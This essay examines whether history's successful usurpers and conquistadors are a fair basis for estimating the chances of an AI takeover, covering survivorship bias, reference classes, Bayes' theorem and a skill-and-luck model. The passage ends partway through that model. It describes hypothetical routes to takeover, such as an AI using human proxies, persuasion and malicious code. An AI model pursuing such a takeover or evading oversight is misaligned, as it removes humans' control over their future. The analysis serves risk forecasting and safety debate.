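# Are history's successful usurpers the right comparison for a highly capable AI?

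## The historical examples and the charge that they are a biased sample

An AI takeover occurs when one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The term is narrower than "loss of control", the phrase more common in official documents, which also covers a system that escapes supervision but does little afterwards. The International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary, the report links such scenarios to systems that could evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

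No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can count how often AI systems try and succeed. One alternative is to study people who did something comparable, such as history's usurpers. A usurper is ordinarily someone who takes supreme power without a recognised right to it, but in this debate the word also covers conquerors who overthrew states with small forces. The most common examples are Julius Caesar, Napoleon, Lenin, Hitler and the Spanish conquistadors. The argument is that if humans could get that far from small beginnings, a machine that plans and persuades better than any human might do so too. Critics object that these are the rare winners among many people who tried and failed.

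### Three conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) presents a version of the argument that people in AI safety have discussed at length. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, to challenge a view held by some people he respected, that one actor can take over the world only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. On that view, an AI would have to start with resources like those of a major state, or grow faster than everyone else for long enough to overtake them all. Growing that much faster would require a burst of progress confined to one place, and holders of the view expected progress to be more widely spread. A companion argument held that China can do far more than the most capable individual and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to surpass that individual by an enormous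 margin before anyone needed to worry.

Kokotajlo answered with three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. His expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. He took the emperor hostage, lost the capital in an uprising in 1520, and returned for the final assault the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war, and seized the emperor at a meeting after promising peace. The Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions, and did not complete their control until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He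 wanted strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and left the empires inland of them in place. By Kokotajlo's account, he had carried out this plan by 1513, seven years after he helped the Portuguese king draw it up.

Kokotajlo concluded from these cases that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly. The conquerors had a minuscule share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves throughout. He attributed their success to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, though readers have disputed this explanation. He said that he was no historian and that case studies could not prove anything about AI, though they might be suggestive. He inferred from them that a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think.

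This is a good way to argue against the view he was opposing. A single instance refutes the claim that something cannot happen, however the instance was found. One can quibble over whether these are instances. None of the three men took over the world, and by 1521 Cortés's side may have had about as many warriors as the other, so his coalition was perhaps no weaker than its enemy at the decisive moment. But he had started with 500 men, and he won by gathering that coalition. Kokotajlo thinks an AI might do the same. He pictures people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

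The trouble begins when people use the same cases to judge how likely a takeover is. That habit has continued, and the list has grown. Writers who warn about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, were still adding to it in January 2026. Beside Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese they now put the Norman knights who won England in 1066, the Manchus who took Beijing from a rebel army in 1644, the East India Company, and the Bolsheviks, who in October 1917 occupied the telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations of Petrograd before their rivals could agree on a response. Caesar, Napoleon, Alexander and Genghis Khan appear as strategists whom no coalition of contemporaries could easily match. (Senators stabbed Caesar to death and a coalition did eventually beat Napoleon, so the description fits their rise better than their end.)

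Other cases involve hired soldiers who turned on their employers, including Rome's Praetorian Guard, the Mamluks of Egypt, the mercenaries of Carthage and Russia's Wagner Group in 2023. Some of them failed. Carthage won its war against the mercenaries, and Wagner's leader called off his march on Moscow within a day. But these cases are cited to warn against arming a force one cannot control, not to show how such attempts usually end.

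### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging how often something works only from the cases in which it worked. A familiar example is the college dropout who founds a giant company, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Travis Kalanick of Uber or Daniel Ek of Spotify. Someone who knows only these names could easily conclude that leaving college is good for a founder. But newspapers seldom write about dropouts whose companies failed. Without knowing how many of them there are, one cannot tell whether dropouts do better or worse than graduates.

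The bias persists even in people who have just had it pointed out to them. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked volunteers to bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate and a dropout. The bet paid a dollar if the chosen founder had built a "unicorn", a startup worth more than a billion dollars. Some volunteers first saw five unicorns, each with the name of a founder who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies, each with the name of a co-founder who had dropped out, and a third group saw no examples.

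Among people who saw examples of graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples. The 857 people in the analysis who saw examples had all acknowledged before betting that the selection was biased. In each of the three groups, about three quarters or more said they were at least fairly confident in their choice. The experiment was about startups and the stakes were small, and the researchers do not claim that the effect would appear in every setting. Still, a reader who is told the story of Pizarro and then briefly warned about cherry-picking is in a rather similar position.

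The bettors needed a base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that share. Lifchits and colleagues worked from a rough estimate that about one in a thousand startups becomes a unicorn. The reference class there is all startups, and the share would presumably be higher among startups whose founders had already built and sold a company. The usefulness of a base rate therefore depends on the choice of class, and two people can agree on every fact about the past while disagreeing about which class a new case belongs to. Most of the argument over usurpers and AI is about which class AI belongs to.

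A set of examples can also mislead through the choice of which successes to include. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population from which an author picks five successes, four of which share some feature. Only six of the population's seventeen successes have that feature, and when the failures are counted too, it is associated more with failure than with success. The author has left out the failures and also chosen successes that fit the story. The usual list of usurpers is open to both criticisms, because it leaves out most of the losers and favours winners with a reputation for cunning over any who were mediocre but well placed.

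### The charge

Applied to AI takeover, the charge is that a list of people who seized great power from small beginnings shows that this is possible, but not how often similar people tried and failed. Suppose historians agreed on twenty such winners (the figure is invented). The list would be the same whether forty people in comparable positions had tried or twenty thousand had, but the base rate of success would be one in two in the first case and one in a thousand in the second.

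Some usurpers failed not long before others succeeded in the same place. Catiline, who died in battle, tried to seize power in Rome fourteen years before Caesar marched on Italy with his army. General Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd about two months before the Bolsheviks took the city, and his move collapsed within days. Both men got far enough for historians to write about them. A plotter whom the police arrested in the first week, or an adventurer whose ship sank on the way out, left a thinner record or none, so even a careful search would probably undercount the failures.

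The charge concerns only how often attempts at usurpation succeed. A critic can make it without thinking that the winners were merely lucky or that an AI takeover is unlikely. The failed attempts missing from the sample might turn out to be few.

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that his examples were a biased sample and replied briefly. He thought it was too much of a coincidence that three enormously successful conquerors came from one small region within a few years of each other, with dozens of lesser ones after them. He also did not believe that the conquistadors had failed many times for each success, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to conquer. He had not heard of Afonso when he began the post. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that the period would have a third similar story,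 then looked for one and found it.

This argument has some merit. The two biggest empires in the Americas both fell, and picking cases by the size of the target, regardless of the outcome, is not cherry-picking. But the charge is about attempts, and Kokotajlo was counting targets. A cluster of successes from one region is also what one would expect if that region had sent out many expeditions and most had achieved little. Afonso is weaker evidence than he seems, because Kokotajlo found him by looking for another success. Kokotajlo might have found a failed expedition just as quickly if he had looked for one.

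A commenter made this point to Kokotajlo in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up thread in which he wrote down forecasts before reading a history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. The commenter wrote that it was important to look at "not just where they succeeded but also where they failed". The Spanish had much less success against the Maya, whose already fragmented lands made them more resilient, and the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. Kokotajlo agreed with most of these particulars but defended the word "conqueror". He argued that what matters is when the conquered lose their last realistic opportunity to expel the invaders, even if full control comes much later. That seems a reasonable test of success, but applying it to Mexico and Peru doesn't show how many other expeditions failed it.

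A sample made up entirely of successes can sometimes be useful. Lifchits and colleagues explain that if the sample is representative of all successes, and a trait is more common in it than in the whole population, then people with the trait succeed more often than people without it. Applying this requires knowing how common the trait is among everyone who tried, including those who failed.

For AI, the trait in question is ability. Nobody supposes a superhumanly capable AI would resemble a would-be usurper picked at random from history. Defenders of the examples say it would rank with or above the most skilled people who ever made the attempt, so the failures of less able people have little bearing on its chances. This defense depends on whether that much ability would set an AI apart from the people who lost, many of whom may have been very able too.

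## The reply that a superhuman AI belongs among the most skilled actors

Defenders of the historical examples usually answer the charge of survivorship bias by pointing to ability. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, contains an early version of this reply. Alexander notes that lions are stronger and faster than humans but end up in zoos because humans are much more intelligent. He then considers the objection that a single superintelligence might be as helpless as a lone human with nothing to build with, whom lions would tear apart. He answers that the superintelligence would have all of human civilisation around it to manipulate, and he uses two people as examples of how far such manipulation can take someone.

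Alexander says Hitler took over a continent through oratory and an understanding of people's darkest prejudices, and asks why anyone should expect superintelligences "to do worse than humans far less skilled than they". His second example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who posted the design on a cryptography forum, kept a store of the currency and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it. Alexander treats Hitler as a lower bound on how bad superintelligent persuaders can be, and Nakamoto as a lower bound for superintelligent programmers with internet access.

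Alexander was answering people who cannot see how a program without a body could gain power, and two examples are enough for that. He was not discussing base rates, but his question contains the reply to the charge of bias. This can be called the upper-tail reply, because the upper tail of a distribution is the small group at its top end, here the most skilled of all the people who might seize power.

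Kokotajlo gave a different version in a comment under his post on the conquistadors. He was fairly convinced that an AI, or perhaps a small group of them, could take over the world even if it surpassed the best humans only by as much as the best humans surpass average ones. He did not think that gap was very big, but thought the one between the conquistadors and the people they conquered was surely smaller. Kokotajlo compared advantages over opponents, whereas Alexander compared ability. Kokotajlo's comparison seems better, since the outcome of a contest depends on the difference between the two sides. The AI's prospects therefore also depend on what its opponents can do, and they would presumably have AI systems of their own.

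### Recent versions

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a blog post about a debate between two friends, makes this reply most bluntly. One friend thought the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that people notice new tricks for gaining power and push back, so there are few easy opportunities. The other, who wrote the post, pointed to powerful historical figures and said "if he could do it so can an ASI!" (artificial superintelligence). On this view, an AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them take over a country.

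To the objection that Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon merely lived at the right time, the post also replies that most such figures had an unusually explicit desire for power and pursued it ingeniously, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance. Scheming on that scale is rare in the general population but much less rare among dictators. This is a reasonable argument that ambition and cunning help, although the pattern may partly arise because people without ambition never try. It does not show that ambitious and cunning people usually win, and the post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail.

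Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a much larger force in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). It was a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thought this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. People had worried about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union on the same grounds, he wrote, so it stood to reason that the same was possible for a much more capable "AI country". Both are precedents for the worry more than for a takeover, since neither state took over the world. His "fairly good shot" seems to rest mainly on the numbers, speed and ability he stipulated.

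*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to the dangers of superintelligence, combines the two approaches. It calls the careers of Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Deng Xiaoping a "human-scale preview" of what a superintelligence could do, and adds that the AI would have a far greater advantage in foresight than Cortés had.

### As good as the best, or better

For some of these writers, the AI only has to match the best humans. Alex Kastner, for example, wrote a scenario in which a company's chief executive rises to political power with the help of an AI called Agent-5. Kastner imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, but tentatively suggested that an AI no better than the top human politicians might be enough if it also had other advantages, such as knowing extremely well what every human actor wants and knows. On this view, the AI belongs in the same class as the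 most skilled people, so their success rate is an estimate of its own.

Alexander makes the stronger claim that the AI is at least as good as the best humans were, and probably far better, so its rate of success would be at least as high as theirs.

*Levels of superpersuasion*, a post that ranks degrees of persuasive power, separates the two claims. An AI at its third level, which the post describes as "right at the limit of what is known to be possible", persuades about as well as the most persuasive people in history, such as Hitler, Rasputin and Steve Jobs. An AI at the fourth level has a much stronger effect than any of them. The writer would not be surprised to see an AI that persuades as well as those leaders did while working on a great many people at once and suiting the message to each, but would be surprised by anything stronger.

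If the AI is merely one of the most skilled actors, every such person who tried and lost is evidence that it might lose too. A defender who says the AI would be far better than those people can discount their losses, but then history is also less informative about the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty of the most skilled people succeeded. If that rate is only a minimum for the AI, the AI could succeed one time in fifty or nearly every time. To argue for the higher figure, a defender needs some reason beyond the record of usurpers to think that extra skill would make such a large difference, because no usurper had that much skill.

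### The argument in four premises

Nobody quoted above sets the reply out formally. Written as premises, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The famous usurpers won because of their skill.
2. A superhuman AI would have at least that much skill in the abilities that matter.
3. Actors with that much skill usually succeed.
4. The AI's circumstances would be no worse than the usurpers' were.

On this view, an AI that tried to take over would probably succeed. Whether it would try is a separate question, which Amodei regards as the key one.

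Skill here means abilities that an actor would bring to another attempt and that someone could in principle measure before knowing the outcome. Circumstances are features of the situation that the actor did not create, such as a weak state or a war.

The claim that the usurpers won through skill can be disputed case by case. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that most notoriously charismatic leaders owed much to their situation. Rasputin's hold over the Tsar and Tsarina, for instance, depended on their belief that he could heal their son. Even the favourable accounts sometimes describe something other than skill. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* attributes Sam Altman's return as chief executive of OpenAI, within five days of the board removing him in 2023, to how much staff, investors and Microsoft had come to depend on him. He presumably needed skill to cultivate those dependencies,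 but he could not have taken them to a new job.

Premise 2 requires a list of the abilities that matter. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post from early 2025, lists predicting how individuals and groups will behave; persuading, delegating and building coalitions; and making plans and acquiring resources over years. Its threshold is AI that does these things better than the best groups of humans, which is a higher bar than outdoing any one statesman. AI systems have already been more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, according to a study that Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462*. But some critics think the source of power isn't on this list. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government that gives him authority as legitimate, not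 because his brain is exceptional.

A commenter on the 2025 post asked about a small agent that ran on a laptop, had little money, and did not seem to threaten anyone. The reply was that such an agent, however well it reasoned, would not count as strategically superhuman unless it had the resources to act on its reasoning. This definition is coherent, but it puts part of premise 4 into premise 2. An AI could then pass every test of planning and persuasion and still not qualify because it lacked money. It seems clearer to define skill without reference to resources and to ask separately what position the AI would be in.

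Defenders leave premise 3 unstated more often than the other premises. It is a claim about the base rate among highly skilled people, which cannot be estimated from a list of winners.

An AI would start in worse circumstances than Caesar, who already commanded legions. It would have no body, legal standing or army, and people might be watching it for signs of trouble. But *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI in control of a leading AI company could reach almost a billion people through chat and slip malicious code into software that runs nearly everywhere. The post also predicts that AI itself will strain society, for example through unemployment, as badly as the crises of the early twentieth century did.

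The prize also differs in size, since the usurpers gained only a country or an empire. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a country would be enough, because twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever they wanted, and an AI with that power could have people build the machines it needed to operate without them. This may be right, but the argument assumes that other countries would not stop the AI first.

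### Possible, likely and easy

The conclusion determines how much of this argument a defender needs. A single case of someone gaining power on the necessary scale is again enough to show that a takeover is possible, provided that the person was no more able than the AI and was in a position no better than one the AI might reach. It doesn't matter how many equally skilled people failed. It also doesn't matter whether the person won through skill, because an AI could be lucky too. Most of what Alexander and Kokotajlo wrote supports the conclusion that a takeover is possible.

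To show that a takeover attempt is likely to succeed, a defender needs premises 2, 3 and 4 together. If people with a given level of skill usually succeed, and the AI has that skill and faces no worse circumstances, then it will usually succeed as well, unless it differs from them in some other way that matters. Each premise has to be fairly secure. Someone who is 70% confident that the AI has the skill, 70% confident that its circumstances would be no worse, and who thinks such actors win 60% of the time, gets a chance of about 29% from this argument. (The AI might also win if a premise fails, so the full figure would be somewhat higher.)

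That inference doesn't use Premise 1. A complete record of attempts by highly skilled people would show how often they succeed, without any need to explain why Caesar won. No such record exists, so defenders use the winners' skill as evidence that skilled people usually win. This is rather weak evidence by itself, because skill could be necessary for winning but seldom sufficient.

An easy takeover is one that the AI would achieve with little effort, in most circumstances and against people who were ready for it. The usurpers' histories don't support the claim that a takeover would be easy in this sense. Hitler's first attempt, in Munich in 1923, put him in prison, and Lenin spent years in exile. People who expect an easy takeover are relying on a gap in ability like the one between humans and lions, and they would probably hold the same view if Hitler and Lenin had never lived. They disagree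 somewhat about how certain the outcome is. In a *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the reviewer puts a "probably" before "dies" and otherwise agrees.

One can also think a takeover is likely without relying on the upper-tail reply. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems with only human-level ability could win through numbers and resources. If he is right, the success rate of brilliant individuals matters little.

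### What a lower bound applies to

Alexander's phrase "lower bound" can apply to the AI's skill or to its results. If a superintelligence is more skilled than Hitler, his skill is by definition a lower bound on its skill. But the AI might still achieve less than he did, just as a poker player who is better than last year's champion may go out on the first day.

Suppose an actor's result depends on skill, circumstances and luck, meaning chance events that nobody in that position could have foreseen or controlled. Suppose also that extra skill never makes the result worse. Then an AI at least as skilled as Hitler would have done at least as well as he did in his place and with his luck. We can't infer from this how it would do in other circumstances, or in the same ones with different luck.

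*Levels of superpersuasion* uses chess to illustrate how circumstances limit skill, claiming that a far superhuman program that can use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. Half may be too small a handicap, since strong programs can give up a lot of material and still win, but there is surely some handicap that skill cannot overcome.

Alexander wrote about how bad such systems "can be". Read carefully, that is a claim about what an AI could achieve if things went as well for it as they did for Hitler. Read this way, the bound holds and supports the conclusion that a takeover is possible. The relevant bound for whether a takeover is likely is the average result of someone with Hitler's skill, across all the ways that person's career might have gone. In some of those careers, police shoot him dead in Munich in 1923, as they did the man marching arm in arm with him.

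## Skilled actors and successful actors as two different reference classes

The defender and the critic both want to estimate an AI's chances from past attempts, but they disagree about which attempts to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn, the Victorian logician, illustrated it with John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis considering a move to Madeira. Venn supposed, using figures he admitted were fanciful, that living there harms nine Englishmen in ten but benefits nine tuberculosis patients in ten. Smith belongs to both groups, so his prospects look terrible or excellent depending on which group his doctor uses.

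Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who held that probabilities are frequencies, gave the standard advice in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which is to use "the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". An insurer does roughly this when it prices a policy using drivers of the same age in the same city rather than all drivers. Each added feature makes the class more like the new case but leaves fewer cases in it, until the class contains only Smith, whose outcome is unknown because he has not gone to Madeira yet. The advice also does not determine which class to use if the doctor has good figures for Englishmen and for tuberculosis patients but none for Englishmen with tuberculosis.

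Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this difficulty also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which of Smith's features should determine that belief. Hájek's remedy was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and he need not have an unconditional chance as well. This removes the contradiction between the two figures, but it doesn't tell Smith which one to use when deciding whether to sail.

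*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), a paper in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. More data would therefore help an insurer more than it would help Smith, and a first attempt at AI takeover would be an individual case like Smith's.

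In these terms, the upper-tail reply appeals to the narrowest class. The critic uses the success rate of everyone who tried to seize power, and the defender narrows the class to people of extreme ability. The defender is right so far, because if ability improves the odds at all, a rate that includes hopeless plotters understates the chances of a brilliant one. The defender's case is weaker on Reichenbach's other condition, that the statistics for the class be reliable.

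### Choosing cases by cause or by result

Conditioning means looking only at cases that share a feature before computing a probability. When estimating the chance of success, it is legitimate to condition on skill, because skill is a cause of the result and an observer can know about it before the attempt. Conditioning on success is invalid here because it makes the estimate 100%, whatever the odds were beforehand.

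People make this mistake more easily when they think of particular names than when it is stated outright. Someone asked for the most skilled people who ever tried to seize power will probably say Caesar, Napoleon and Genghis Khan, who are famous largely because they won. The defender needs the class of everyone of similar ability who made the attempt. It would include Hannibal, who destroyed several Roman armies in Italy but never took Rome. It might also include Wallenstein, who raised enormous armies for the Habsburg emperor in the Thirty Years' War. Officers on his own side killed him in 1634 after the emperor came to suspect him of treachery, though historians still argue about what he intended. Either man would fit on the usual list if he had ended up ruling an empire.

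Even someone who looks for skilled losers can make a subtler version of the mistake. People who know how a career ended tend to judge the winner as more able, so a list of "skilled" actors drawn from history books may in effect be a list of winners. It is safer to judge skill by evidence from before the attempt. Caesar's campaigns in Gaul count as evidence of his ability because he fought them before he marched on Italy, but the success of the march does not.

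Kokotajlo seems to accept that the class should include those who failed, since he defended the conquistador cases partly by arguing that there had not been many failures. He also did not consider the conquistadors exceptionally talented by nature. He thought three exceptional commanders from one small region would be "too much innate talent", and he credited them with more experience of this kind of venture than their opponents had. A defender who presents Cortés and Pizarro as supremely gifted is therefore claiming more than Kokotajlo did.

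### A thousand attempts

An invented example shows how much the two classes can differ. Suppose 1,000 people try to seize power. Of the 100 who are gifted, 10% succeed, and of the other 900, 2% succeed. That makes 10 gifted winners and 18 others, so 36% of the winners are gifted, although gifted people made only 10% of the attempts.

A gifted person has a 10% chance of success. A critic who applies the overall success rate of 2.8% underestimates that chance. Someone who reads only the biographies of the 28 winners sees every gifted person succeed, because the 90 gifted people who lost are left out. That reader is still correct to notice that brilliant people are unusually common among the winners.

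It is also easy to mistake the 36% for a gifted person's chance of winning, when it is the share of winners who were gifted. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, connects the two:

P(success | gifted) = P(gifted | success) × P(success) ÷ P(gifted) = 0.357 × 0.028 ÷ 0.10 = 0.10

The vertical bar means "given". The biographies supply only the first of the three numbers needed for the calculation. The other two are the overall success rate and the share of all attempts that gifted people made, and both require a count of the losers. Without that count, the same 28 biographies are compatible with very different odds:

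| People who tried | Gifted people who tried | Gifted winners | Other winners | A gifted person's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 18 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 1% |

Gifted people are five times as likely to win as the others in every row. A defender could therefore show that skill helps enormously and still not know whether skilled people usually win. Showing that every winner was gifted would not be enough either. If all 28 winners in the middle row had come from the 100 gifted people, a gifted person's chance would be 28%, and most gifted people would still lose.

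Although the example sorts people into two groups and real ability comes in degrees, a historian would still need to count the losers. The historian could study a fair sample of able people who tried instead of finding all 10,000 attempts, but would have to choose them on evidence from before their attempts and then look up what happened to each.

### An actor better than everyone in the class

The defender can reply that even gifted people are the wrong comparison. If the AI is much better than any human, grouping it with the gifted is as mistaken as grouping them with the mediocre. On this view, the AI falls outside every reference class we have, so the 10% is not an estimate of its chances.

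*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a post from August 2025, makes a similar argument about people who work with AI: success rates from before AI tools are as obsolete for them as travel times from the age of horses. The post predicts that the best result a person could achieve will rise by orders of magnitude, while the probability of total failure will stay about the same. That is good news for someone founding a company, but it does not help a defender of the upper-tail reply, because the defender and the critic disagree about the probability of failure.

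In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same premise but conclude that past cases cannot be used to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, which they call "an event like no other". They treat uniqueness as a matter of degree. Past tosses are a highly reliable guide to a coin, while estimates of car accidents might vary by about 20% depending on the data chosen. Political upheavals are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is much harder still. Their subject is extinction, which is narrower than takeover, and they object to using such forecasts in public policy, not to forecasting as such. They also allow that history can give qualitative insight. Their argument is strong against a precise figure but weaker against a rough lower bound.

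But a defender who puts the AI outside every reference class can't use the successful usurpers as evidence either. It would be inconsistent to treat Caesar as evidence about the AI's odds and dismiss Hannibal as merely human. The defender can still use the success rate among gifted people, 10% in the example, as a minimum for an AI in similar circumstances.

How far above the minimum the AI would be depends on how one extrapolates. An actuary whose client is older than anyone in the mortality tables can extend the trend, with more uncertainty, because she has death rates for many younger ages. But the 1,000 attempts supply only two points, 2% for ordinary people and 10% for gifted ones. Suppose the AI is as far above gifted people as they are above ordinary people. Its chance is 18% if each step of that size adds eight percentage points, 50% if each step multiplies the chance by five, and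 38% if each step multiplies the odds (the ratio of wins to losses) by the same factor as the first step did.

After one more step, the first rule gives 26%, the third gives 77%, and the second gives 250%, which is impossible. The two points are not enough to tell whether the first or third rule is better, or whether some different rule applies.

Someone might treat predictions of unprecedented events as a class of their own. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from October 2005, one participant proposed collecting past predictions of events that the forecaster had described as unlike anything else, and counting how many came true. Another replied that when the class is not obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'". The count would be possible, but we would probably learn more from it about people who make such predictions than about AI.

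### Estimates from several classes

One way to handle the choice of reference class is to try many. In May 2023, Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the dangers of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do the full range of intellectual work) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this. He wanted a prior, a starting estimate that people would then adjust in light of other arguments.

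Freitas-Groff's priors for AGI control over current human resources ranged from 5% to 60%, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, with means of about 16% to 26%. His priors for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. The first range mostly measures a share of resources, not the probability of the kind of AI takeover that matters for the upper-tail reply. A figure of 20% could describe an AI certain to control a fifth of resources or one with a one-in-five chance of controlling everything. Freitas-Groff also noted that such control could in theory benefit people.

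His summary lists six classes, none of which consists of usurpers: newly intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, governments and corporations, past inventions, AI systems to date, and defective products. He looked for sets of events that a catastrophe from AGI would plausibly represent "ex ante", before anyone knew the result. A list of successful usurpers would fail this test. The class of all attempts by highly skilled people might pass it, if anyone could count them.

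People often compare the arrival of superhuman AI with the arrival of humans among other animals. According to the figures Freitas-Groff used, half of the species of very large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. But as far as he knew, no other intelligent species had such an effect, so an estimate based on humans alone uses only the most successful species. He therefore also averaged the effect over the eight species of great ape, which gives about 6%, and over some 450 species of primate, which gives about 0.1%.

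Greater intelligence has not always brought control. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observed that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A defender who says that a superhuman AI resembles humans far more than it resembles gorillas may well be right, but needs to argue for it.

Freitas-Groff gave this class the most weight, but he called the whole exercise rough and invited readers to change the weights. He thought that a wide range of answers was still informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and readers can see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, wrote that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems too strong, but an estimate that falls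 from 50% to 0.1% when one changes the set of species is weak evidence.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the statistics of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case itself. For some tasks the outside view does better. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) described Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and on average finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they had also said one day before the deadline. Yudkowsky accepted such results but objected to people who applied the lesson to unprecedented events and then treated any further argument as a sign of bias.

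Yudkowsky wrote that a student's next essay is like another ball from the same barrel. With AI, people choose different sets of past cases for comparison. One commenter had grouped belief in a coming "Singularity", by which Yudkowsky usually meant an explosive growth in machine intelligence, with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave these a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson looked at past jumps in the rate of growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, and projected that the next would have a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that yielded only weak and vague predictions.

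Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered many other arguments and had never tried to end the conversation. He added that Yudkowsky's reasoning also depended on abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should look at how well those had worked for others. This is a fair point, because a defender who argues from the power of intelligence instead of from historical cases still has to show that intelligence brings power as reliably as they assume.

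Yudkowsky would trust the outside view only where the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other. Usurpers do not meet this condition as a comparison for AI. Caesar, Pizarro and Lenin had little in common, but each was a single human being who had to sleep and could not be in two places at once. An AI that could run as many copies would differ from all three. This weakens the critic's case as well as the defender's, because a critic who argues that an AI would probably lose since most usurpers do is relying on the same comparison. The low success rate is a good reason to ask what would make an AI different, but it does not establish that an AI would probably lose.

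Kokotajlo (2021) later criticized this kind of loose talk in *Taboo "Outside View"*, arguing that people were using the term for far more than forecasts based on reference classes. They applied it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, and even feeling that a claim sounded too strange to be true. He worried that all of these uses were gaining credibility from experiments that had tested only reference classes, and recommended that people drop the term and name the method they were using.

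One replacement he suggested was "analogy", which he described as like a reference class but with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. His own comparison with three conquistadors fits that description.

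## How much skill a rare success reveals

The example of the thousand attempts divided people into gifted and ordinary and assigned each group a success rate. A slightly richer model starts with skill and luck instead. It gives the average skill of the people who win a rare prize, and shows that a newcomer with exactly that skill would have a surprisingly low chance of winning it.

### A threshold for success

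In a simple model, everyone who tries to seize power has a skill score S and a luck score L, and an attempt succeeds if S + L exceeds a threshold T. Luck here means everything other than skill that affects the result, so it includes both circumstances and chance, though the two can behave quite differently.

Suppose that S and L are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, so extreme values of either are very rare. If we measure skill in standard deviations, someone with a skill of 1 is more skilled than about 84% of the people who try, and someone with a skill of 2 is more skilled than about 98%.

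It remains to specify how much luck varies compared with skill. The variance of a score is its standard deviation squared, and the variances of independent scores add up. The skill share is the part of the total variance that comes from skill:

skill share = variance of S ÷ (variance of S + variance of L) = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of L)

The skill share is 50% if luck varies as much as skill, 20% if luck has twice the standard deviation of skill (and so four times the variance), and 80% if luck has half the standard deviation of skill.

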